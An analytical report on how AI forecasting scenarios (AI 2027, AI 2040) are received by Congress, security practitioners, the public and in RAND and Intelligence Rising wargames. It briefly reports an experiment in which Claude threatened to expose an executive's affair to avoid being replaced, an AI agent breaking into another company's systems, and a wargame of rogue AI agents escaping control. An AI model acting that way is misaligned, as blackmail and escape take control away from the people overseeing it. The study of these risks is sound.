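In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a television news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and, later, a scene from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and that "the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". No member or witness mentions AI 2027 in the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

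Krishnamoorthi's remarks suggest that a politician can fear both China and AI itself. Within a few sentences he moved from an AI that nobody controls to one that China controls, much as Vance had done a month earlier. But he also wanted companies to hold back any AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe, and he announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

Much of AI 2027's subject matter came up anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that it might be possible to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. When Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and development, Mark Beall, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, called this the "very clear red line in which the danger starts". Beall also distinguished the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage from the race towards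 superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". Other speakers had treated the two as one race. If uncontrollable systems looked imminent, Beall wanted a narrow dialogue with China and some way to verify what each side was doing, which is roughly what answering Vance's objection would require.

Members were most alarmed by an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Neal Dunn, another Republican, asked whether he should be worried about his own computer. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

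The members heard most of the ingredients of AI 2027 but not the story that connects them. When Dusty Johnson asked whether getting safety right would slow America down, Clark said that so far he saw no trade-off, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, said that too much emphasis on safety absolutely could. The discussion then moved on to data centres. The committee in AI 2027 can't put the question off, because it has a possibly treacherous system, a rival two months behind and a vote to take. A scenario makes people face the conflict between safety and speed, whereas witnesses at a hearing can each give a reasonable answer without anyone having to reconcile them.

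### What security practitioners already believe

One vice president and one hearing are a small sample. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveys a larger group of national security practitioners about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people to take the survey, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 per cent had served in the US government, half of them for at least ten years.

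The sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, and people who care about AI risk were probably more likely to spend up to fifty minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show who had read AI 2027 or what they thought of it. Events at the time may have influenced the answers more than AI 2027 did. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, as saying that the survey opened right after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared. The survey closed just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems.

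The practitioners' median date for AI with human-level ability in all domains was 2032. That falls between the latest medians of AI 2027's two main forecasters, 2030 for Kokotajlo and 2035 for Lifland, although each used his own definition of AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also compared their results with the AI Futures Project's model and found the dates close.

The practitioners disagreed with AI 2027 much more about the takeoff. They expected AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains to follow about five years later, and twenty said it would never come. In AI 2027, the equivalent step takes months. AI 2027 treats five years as at the slow end of what is plausible. That much time would include at least one presidential election and allow for negotiating a treaty. Officials and forecasters can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive but still plan for quite different crises.

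Forecasters and officials may also use the same words for different events. The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. But only about a quarter put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than ten million people by 2050 at 10 per cent or higher, and most put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent. Many of them must think that people could lose control of AI without an ending like that of AI 2027. Some described a slow erosion of oversight in their comments, as staff forget how to do the work they have handed over to machines. A forecaster and an official could agree on a one in three chance of "loss of control" when one meant the end of humanity and the other a serious administrative failure, and they might not notice the difference until much later.

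Fifty-four per cent of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent thought it would reduce it. Yet when asked to balance speed against safety, only 29 per cent leaned towards speed, while 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 38 per cent towards neither. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Such an agreement is much easier to accept than a pause in developing AI, so this doesn't refute the critic who thinks a pause will always lose. Respondents had less faith in international coordination than in any other way of preventing a catastrophe. Like Vance, many of them seem to doubt that a deal would hold.

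Their comments on expertise are the most relevant to how officials read technical scenarios. Respondents complained that the government has too few people who can test AI systems or check what companies claim about them. One described policymakers as poorly equipped to separate "promotional hype from technical reality". Respondents were thinking mainly of companies with something to sell, but officials who lack this expertise can't check a forecaster's progress multiplier either.

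### The public

The public mostly learned about AI 2027 from other people's accounts of it, though its authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had 166,000 viewers in the first few weeks. Election forecaster Nate Silver and writer Maria Konnikova, both poker players, debated on their podcast whether an AI could manipulate people as well as the story suggests. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show called Doom Debates, thought the scenario didn't go far enough but expected it to appear in history books, if any were written. The hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI, called the scenario "pretty bad stuff" and noted its authors' links to LessWrong. Somebody edited a dancing anime girl into the website's panel of figures, and a San Francisco bar showed the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

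These are signs of attention, but the number of visitors doesn't show how many finished the story or opened the boxes that hold its caveats. The public's objections were also less likely to reach the authors. One YouTube host went through the scenario page by page, declined to give his own view, and got 575 comments when he asked for his viewers'. The AI Futures Project tried to read some of them and decided not to respond, although it had answered Wei Dai and Azhar point by point. Whether an objection got an answer depended partly on whether the person making it already belonged to the forecasters' circle, though a team of five can't answer everyone and many of the comments may have deserved no answer.

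The team did not expect the public to be very alarmed. They predicted that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polling in 2027, even after AIs had become expert hackers. This was partly because the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and partly because it is hard for any issue to score highly in the poll. Climate change had scored 1 per cent the month before. The host of AI Explained thought the team underestimated the public's reaction.

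### A date without its caveat

In May 2025 Kokotajlo told Douthat that AI 2027 was one of several possible scenarios, and that his own best guess had moved to 2028. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), was headlined "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which included the year but not the qualification.

The team had already tried to explain the date in their round-up of reactions, a few weeks after publication, where they wrote that their median was later than their mode and that they had said so several times. They did not put a note on the website's front page until November 2025. By then Vance had read the scenario, Douthat's headline had been out for six months, and many people had watched a video about AI 2027 without visiting the site, where they would have needed to go to see the note.

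The title also undercut the note, because anyone who names the scenario mentions 2027, while people can retell the story without mentioning modes and medians. The climate researchers who designed the newest emissions scenarios gave them names such as High and Medium, which are dull but don't suggest a forecast. Even readers who see a caveat may not keep it in mind, as Green and Brock found with their fact and fiction labels.

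Survey results can lose their caveats in the retelling, just as stories do. At the launch of the practitioner survey, Mauro reports, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 per cent. She also said that over half of them put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That was true of 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave a usable answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. She had led the survey and knew its figures well, but she still left out the qualifications when she summarised it aloud. Someone who summarises AI 2027 for a minister will probably leave out its caveats too.

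### Can a scenario feed the race it describes?

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts, because people can hear it and act on it. This capacity is called reflexivity. If enough depositors hear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, as when a flood warning leads a town to raise its walls. Chris Smith's claim that people made RCP8.5 implausible by slowing the growth of emissions partly describes this second effect.

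Some critics think AI 2027 is a self-fulfilling forecast. According to the notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* about relations between the two countries, one speaker claims that AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself true. If American officials read that China will steal their models and never stop racing, they may decide that they can't stop either. Chinese officials can read the same text and draw the same conclusion about America.

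AI 2027 addresses this charge in a footnote. It says that some writers mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of bringing about what they describe, that AI 2027 "emphatically" does not do this, and that its authors hope the events in the story never happen. This answers any accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't settle how the story affects its readers. A forecast can help cause an event that its authors don't want, as when a sincere warning that a bank is about to fail starts a run on it.

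A better reply is that the race was already under way. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, reminded the House hearing that he had warned of an "AI arms race" in the *Boston Globe* two years earlier, long before AI 2027 appeared. The hearing also showed that members of Congress could talk at length about racing China to superintelligence without citing the scenario. Nobody has shown that an official or a company moved faster because of the scenario. It also contains a strong argument against racing, because almost everyone dies in the ending where the committee votes to continue.

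Yet a reader can accept that argument and still choose to race. Suppose an official assigns a rough harm score to each option. He gives racing 30, because of the danger of losing control, a pause that China joins zero, and a pause that China ignores 100. If p is the chance that China ignores a pause, the expected harm from pausing is 100p, so he should pause when p is below 30 per cent. At first he puts p at 25 per cent, so he would pause.

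Then he reads a frightening story. It makes him raise his estimate of the harm from racing to 50, so he would accept a pause at any p below 50 per cent. But the story also includes Chinese spies, a stolen model and a rival two months behind, so he raises p to 60 per cent. He is now more afraid of AI than before, but he has switched from pausing to racing.

Each side in the argument over Vance focused on one of these numbers. The defender cared whether officials had begun to see AI itself as dangerous, and the critic cared whether officials believed China would ever stop. A writer who wants to encourage a pause has to change both beliefs, and so must make an agreement with China as vivid and believable as the theft. The AI 2027 team had not found a slower ending whose geopolitics convinced them. Their later scenario, AI 2040, is an explicit proposal for what governments should do.

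Reflexivity also makes AI 2027 hard to score, because the scenario could change the events it predicts. If it helped persuade governments to slow down, its later chapters would not come true, and anyone who checked it against events would judge it a bad forecast. Kulveit would probably collect his $100, but the scenario's writers would be delighted by the slowdown.

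## Tabletop exercises: RAND's Day After AGI and Intelligence Rising

Players in a tabletop exercise have to decide what they would do, within an hour or so and in front of people who may disagree with them, whereas a reader of AI 2027 can follow the committee's vote on Agent-4 without deciding how they would have voted. RAND runs short exercises for officials and analysts, each about a single AI crisis. Intelligence Rising, developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, is a longer game about a race between states and companies. In both, players can dispute the story as it unfolds, but only the parts its designers have left open.

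### Inside a RAND session

RAND calls its method "The Day After" and used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary information warfare crisis.

The AI version lasts two hours and requires no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. Each player represents an office but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they can ask questions. They then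 discuss the courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared and make a recommendation to the president.

In the second turn, the expert returns with later news, usually worse, and the players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also work backwards to what the government could have done before the crisis. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the judgements the players' advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", players wished somebody had already written.

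The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the changes the designers specify, politics, technology and the country's weak points are the same as today. This saves a lot of explaining, but it assumes that AI could cause a crisis before governments have adapted to it. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance, so American policy will probably develop in response to incidents. That may well be true, but it is a view about politics, and it makes the exercise mostly about response. Whether players can discuss prevention depends on whether their group gets to work backwards from the crisis.

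Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. That comes to 13 or 14 players in a typical session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later reported hundreds of simulations.

### Two Moonshots: what counts as AGI?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the first scenario that RAND reported on. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company calls AGI.

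The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues mention two common kinds of definition. One requires an AI to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, and the other emphasises how quickly the AI could become superhuman. A player using the first definition may think the company has built something like a very capable employee and that the government has years to adjust, while a player using the second may think the government has weeks. They could agree that the company has AGI and still disagree about almost everything the president should do.

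The advice also depended on whether players believed in a first-mover advantage, meaning that whoever gets AGI first gains a lead that others can't easily close. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider helping American companies in ways that might destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

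Readers had the same disagreement over Vance's interview, but here both sides were in one room and had to advise the same president. This is good evidence that an exercise can reveal differences in meaning that readers of a shared text would miss. "AGI" is an ideal type in Star and Griesemer's sense, useful partly because it is vague. People can discuss it for a long time without noticing that they mean different things by it, but they notice quite soon if one of them wants to nationalise a company and another wants to wait.

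Two Moonshots also leaves the central technical claim open, since players know what the company believes about its system but not whether the company is right. Many players concluded that the government needed a way to check such claims and to judge whether 12 months was a realistic target for China. Non-experts can contribute to that discussion without understanding how to train a model, because it is about what to do when you can't verify what an expert tells you.

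### Robot Insurgency: who did it?

The second scenario begins with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible.

In all four runs, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly, in case Beijing was about to move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. A wrong guess would be very damaging, because a government can hardly prepare to fight China while asking it for close technical cooperation.

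Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These are probably the exercise's most useful results, because an official can adopt them without accepting the designers' account of who the attackers were.

Smith and colleagues report that 50 people played across the four sessions, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Seven of the officials were current or former principals, meaning senior decision-makers, and ten were staff. All 11 players in the fourth session were officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

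This variation could have shown whether officials and analysts read the same crisis differently, but Smith and colleagues pool the results rather than compare sessions. When they report what "participants" in every session wanted, they are mostly describing analysts. The officials were not typical of officials in general. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy or had responsibilities AGI might affect, then added others recommended by invitees and its own AI experts. People who accept such an invitation probably take AGI more seriously than their colleagues do.

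### What the script fixed

The second turn of Robot Insurgency takes place a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

A player who blamed China in the first turn can't maintain that view or suggest that China released the agents and is only pretending to have lost control of them. Real governments can argue for months over who carried out a cyberattack, but here the designers settle the question that the players considered most important. Smith and colleagues explain that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because people often describe the potential harm as very large, although it is unclear how it might come about.

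The results from the two turns support different conclusions. In the first turn, the designers ensured that players would ask who was responsible, but the players worked out themselves that the possible answers called for incompatible responses. In the second, every group wanted cooperation with China, a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, and some way to counterattack. Their agreement is evidence of what people want once they accept that an AI has escaped, but not that an AI will escape, and running the scenario more times wouldn't change that.

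Nothing the players do in the first turn seems able to prevent the second. In their paper on Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the simplest type of wargame a decision game. Players answer questions about a prompt and explain their reasons, but their choices don't affect what happens next. Robot Insurgency is close to a decision game. A group that spends the first turn protecting the power grid learns what its members think about doing so, but not whether it would have worked.

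RAND had a practical reason to settle some questions in advance. If players could dispute everything, they might spend the two hours on whether an AI could escape and never reach the response. Something like this happened in a later series of exercises for European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The debate was useful because it showed that governments need such thresholds, but it took time that the designers had probably meant for something else.

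A fixed premise is less of a problem if later runs change it. Smith and colleagues plan versions of Robot Insurgency in which players can attribute the attack quickly, or in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. They may also give players finished playbooks to criticise. Comparing these runs with the first four would show which capabilities change the players' advice. They could also add a version in which the evidence never becomes clear, to test whether players still want the back channel when they can't be sure China is innocent.

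### Later exercises in the series

The European exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report*. In the scenario, criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and no AI escapes human control. The crisis is awkward because the government has funded FlowGPT's developer and promoted it as a national champion, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset.

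Shamir and colleagues found that officials had to rely on the developer's account of the risks because they had no reliable way to check it. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and that has few safeguards, so the government's influence over the first company is now of little use. This twist is also fixed, so an official who thinks a downloadable model would arrive months later, leaving time to strengthen hospitals and banks, can't use the delay. But the scenario is about a ministry that has to regulate a firm it has subsidised. This is a familiar problem for officials, who can bring as much knowledge to it as any AI researcher.

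*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 players. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic while states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI was "a force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak, so a health minister could fund it without having any opinion about AI.

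The most recent exercises are about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven et al., 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from business and civil society as well as government. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The paper's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has to respond. But the games start from a severe AI-driven disruption, so the warnings are partly a reaction to what the players had just heard. The games can show that existing unemployment schemes would struggle in such a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is, which is a question for labour economists.

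RAND has also begun to use its exercises as evidence in other research. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five exercises with interviews and published studies to argue that businesses and civil society can help manage AI risks. This is a sensible way to use a game, since researchers can check what they observed in it against the other two sources.

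*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies now prepare for the day after as well. Lawson (2026), a critic of cybersecurity policy, responds sharply in *The Day After 2* and sees a familiar pattern in the news. For thirty years, he argues, people have talked about digital catastrophe as if it were inevitable and expected the public to panic. He says journalists then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, because serious people are worried enough to rehearse it.

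This criticism of RAND is only partly fair. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical, and Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". But Girven also calls the sessions a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. More sessions do provide more evidence about how players react, though a busy reader could easily take hundreds of simulations as hundreds of pieces of evidence about AGI itself.

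### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising gives players much more influence over the story. It began as an unstructured role-playing exercise, and its designers wrote the first full set of rules in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or four to five hours each.

The players form four teams, two representing governments (the United States and China) and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its AI research effort. It can keep either choice secret. The teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice.

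Every team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard power, which is mainly military; soft power, which is influence; and cyber power, which is used for attacks and espionage. Research moves a team up a technology tree with four levels. The top level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products also cause problems, which the game calls "concerns", and unsolved concerns reduce a score for global stability. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, with better odds if the players have done more safety research.

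Some patterns came up again and again:

- Companies raced each other. They told governments that safety was important, but often neglected it themselves until the last moment.
- Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. A team could lead for most of the game and then discover that a rival had copied its work.
- Teams often reached radically transformative AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it.
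- Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them.

The most striking result is that no team about to deploy ever chose to wait because of safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered this option in almost every game, and many players came from backgrounds where AI safety concerns are well known. Some groups did pause development earlier in the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this often prevented a catastrophe. Stopping seems to have been much easier before anyone was close to winning.

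The game also made its three facilitators considerably more worried about races, especially about a war that starts because one state thinks another is about to deploy radically transformative AI. They came to think that the United States and China would need to guarantee each other's independence before either reached that point. They even became more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protected Western states' autonomy, because they thought the alternative might be a global catastrophe.

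### The world or the rules?

A race that appears in game after game might result from how AI and international politics work, or only from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game mechanics behind each recurring pattern, which makes the cause easier to judge. The last column of the table shows what the players still had to decide.

| Recurring pattern | Rules that encourage it | What players decided |
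|---|---|---|
| Companies race to the most advanced AI | Teams have their own victory conditions, and research moves them up the technology tree | Whether to share safety work or slow down |
| States steal AI secrets | Teams have cyber power and can act in secret | Whether to attack, and whom |
| Parties break agreements | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply | Whether to keep their word |
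| Governments respond too late | Company research keeps producing new problems, and a government has two actions a turn | Which problems to deal with first |
| American policy changes suddenly | The United States holds an election every two turns, and dice help decide it | How the new president behaves |

The rules almost completely explain some of these patterns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Governments then fell behind partly because of this design. The design isn't arbitrary, since it reflects the history of cars and social media, which governments regulated late. But the evidence for the pattern comes from that history, and the 43 games add little to it.

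The arithmetic of a game's rules can also produce a pattern in its results. Suppose four parties sign a treaty and each has a 25 per cent chance of secretly breaking it. The chance that all four comply is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, so at least one will cheat in about 68 per cent of games, even though each party is fairly trustworthy. With two parties, the figure is 44 per cent. The same applies when several teams deploy the most advanced AI at once, because each rolls separately for safety and a single failure leads to a bad ending. This rule can therefore make a crowded race look dangerous. A single failure may also be enough in the real world, but a designer has to argue for that separately.

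The designers also chose to make AI progress faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted players to consider that AI might advance faster than they expected. The faster pace also meant that the politics would still be familiar by the end of the game. The designers later found, to their dismay, that this pace had been surprisingly accurate up to 2024. That doesn't validate the game's other rules. They admit, for instance, that they concentrated on giant companies and missed how much start-ups would lead the field.

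The refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because the rules allowed a delay and every team declined it. It suggests that people who know about the dangers will still take a serious risk when they are playing a company that is about to win. But the players also knew that the game was ending and that waiting might gain them nothing, whereas an executive who waits six months still has a company afterwards. Players can also gamble with humanity more readily than real leaders can, because nobody dies when a game goes badly. The same difference weakens the evidence that losing states start wars. A team about to lose risks very little by attacking, while a real government would be risking its own cities.

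Findings about China are the weakest. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about AI safety. But most players were from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that many felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The games therefore show how a mostly Western group of people interested in AI imagines the Chinese government. Oddly, these players still made the facilitators less worried about a Chinese victory.

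Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. They regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Most of the others were for groups such as university courses, think tanks, student societies and AI companies.

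There is another reason to be cautious about the facilitators' growing fear of races. Judging by the experiments on conjunctions and on Canada's possible break-up, people tend to overestimate how likely an outcome is once they have thought through the steps that lead to it. The facilitators have thought through an AI race dozens of times, in detail and with real people arguing across the table. They may have learned something important about how races go wrong, or races may just have become very easy for them to imagine, and we can't tell which from their own report.

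### What a game can show

According to a summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels distinguishes four kinds of game that can inform policy. The first is used to draw out how experts think the parts of a problem fit together, the second to generate new options, and the third to judge players' decisions against a standard. The fourth varies the conditions between games to see how players' behaviour changes, and it is the only kind that can distinguish results that reflect the world from results produced by the game's rules.

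For Intelligence Rising, this would mean changing one rule at a time. The designers could slow down the technology, remove the final turn, or give governments a reliable way to inspect each other's data centres. If players still raced after a change, that rule would be less likely to explain the race. The designers made one such change in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" that sets out ways to govern advanced AI, but they left games that used it out of their analysis. They found that players in government teams struggled to invent effective policies. Comparing games with and without the policy tree might show whether those players lacked imagination or just needed a list of options.

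Smith and colleagues, citing Edward Parson's essay "What Can You Learn from a Game?", recommend games for problems where people don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related. The exercises support this modest claim. One of the four groups that played Robot Insurgency realised that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks the government would need to coordinate its response. That exposed a flaw in any plan that relies on those networks, even though the other three groups didn't raise it. The number of groups that raise a problem matters only for estimating how often things will go wrong, and even 43 games are of little use for that, because their designers chose the odds.

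### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The same distinction applies to the exercises behind AI 2027. The AI Futures Project lists wargames among the scenario's sources, along with trend extrapolations, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Larsen, Dean and colleagues mention in *AI 2040* that the project also drew on tabletop exercises for its later scenario.

The support these exercises give the story depends on how they were set up. If the players began with an AI that was already automating research, the writers could learn a lot from some 25 exercises about how a president, a chief executive or a Chinese leader might respond, but nothing about whether AI will get that far by 2027. If the facilitator decided how fast the AI improved, the exercises give no independent support for the speed of the takeoff. And if the players were mostly people the team already knew, they may have shared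 much of the writers' view of how the White House behaves.

Forecasters who use tabletop exercises also risk counting the same belief twice. One who expects a race might design an exercise with a race in it, watch the players race, and then write a scenario in which the race seems more realistic because people acted it out. The players' improvisations can still improve the story, for example by revealing that a decision would fall to somebody the writers had forgotten. But readers who see wargames listed next to trend extrapolations may treat the wargames as independent evidence about the future. To judge whether they are, readers would need to know the starting conditions, the rules for progress and who played, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide for their own game.

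### What players can do that readers can't

Players in RAND's exercise can ask an expert to explain any claim about an AI model that they don't understand. This helps with the basic difficulty officials face when they read technical scenarios. But the expert is there to brief players on the fictional crisis, so if a player asks in the second turn whether the agents are really out of control, the answer is yes. Players would learn more if the expert also explained at the end which parts of the story specialists dispute.

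Players' objections sometimes change the game. Computing power became so important in Intelligence Rising that the designers added a new mechanic for it at a participant's request. This meets one test for a boundary object, which is that a user's objection should change it. Other objections had less effect. Players often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the players might be right about how markets work, but suggest that they also had trouble imagining extreme outcomes, and cite the East India Company as a precedent. Designers can always explain an objection as a failure of imagination, which is a good reason for other people to run some of the games.

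Finally, a game can leave a record of disagreement. In two runs of Robot Insurgency, players discussed what the government should ask the public to do. Some wanted civil defence, in which people might destroy robots and other machines that could become dangerous. Others argued that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. The players never agreed, and Smith and colleagues report both positions. Crisis planners can use that dispute, whereas a scenario writer would have had to choose one response for the story.

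The records would be more useful if they showed who disagreed. Notes that separated officials from analysts, or technical specialists from everyone else, would show whether the exercise had combined different kinds of knowledge or one group had simply deferred to the other. The facilitator could also ask each player how likely the central premise is, before the first briefing and again after the last. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that playing can change people's beliefs a great deal, but they describe this as an impression, and a separate study with surveys and interviews was still under way when they wrote. Two short questionnaires would take perhaps five minutes of RAND's two hours and would show whether officials leave with a better plan, a stronger belief in the threat of rogue AI agents, or both.

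## AI 2040: a scenario written as a policy recommendation

AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, is the AI Futures Project's second long scenario. In it, the American government does what the team thinks it should, and the writers try to work out what would happen next. Thomas Larsen led the work and wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others.

### The deal of 2029

Without a deal, the AI companies in the story would reach superintelligence around 2030. *What Is AI 2040?*, Ryuta Hamamoto's (2026) guide for the Japanese consulting firm Timewell, summarizes the plot year by year. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes that America and China stop racing, and China accepts.

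The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin with measures that are easy to check. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies may keep running their existing models but may not train new ones. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

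Research restarts in 2030 under what the team call total research transparency. Companies publish nearly all their AI research, including how they train each model, but keep the finished weights and customers' conversations private. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field. Governments hold it at that level while people and AIs work on alignment, then allow a careful move to superintelligence in 2040.

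The deal also includes a fail-safe called "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so each country can easily reach the other's. If the deal collapses, both countries lose the computing power they gained under it.

### One passage, several kinds of claim

The *AI 2040* website describes the plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". But the team add that they recommend only the plan's adoption, and that the effects that follow are predictions. They don't expect governments to adopt it, but Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

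The passage about 2029 shows how easily a reader could confuse recommendations with predictions, since the story's grammar doesn't distinguish them. The president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end", China agrees, and inspectors then find almost all the chips. The president's speech is a recommendation. China's answer is a prediction of what Beijing would do if an American president made such an offer, and the inspectors' success is a prediction about technology. The election just before the speech is a forecast of what the team think may happen anyway. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "have to behave in believable ways".

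Five members of the team put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at between 3 and 15 per cent, so a reader who takes the whole passage as a forecast will wrongly think the team expect a deal in 2029. But the team do seriously believe that China would say yes, a claim that experts on China could dispute and that readers will miss if they take the whole passage as a wish.

Hamamoto made a mistake of this kind himself and corrected it. The first version of his guide gave 42 per cent as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success. The figure is actually Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if governments attempt Plan A from early 2029. Multiplying it by the 3 to 15 per cent chance that Plan A happens gives a roughly 1 to 6 per cent chance that the world both follows Plan A and gets a great future from it.

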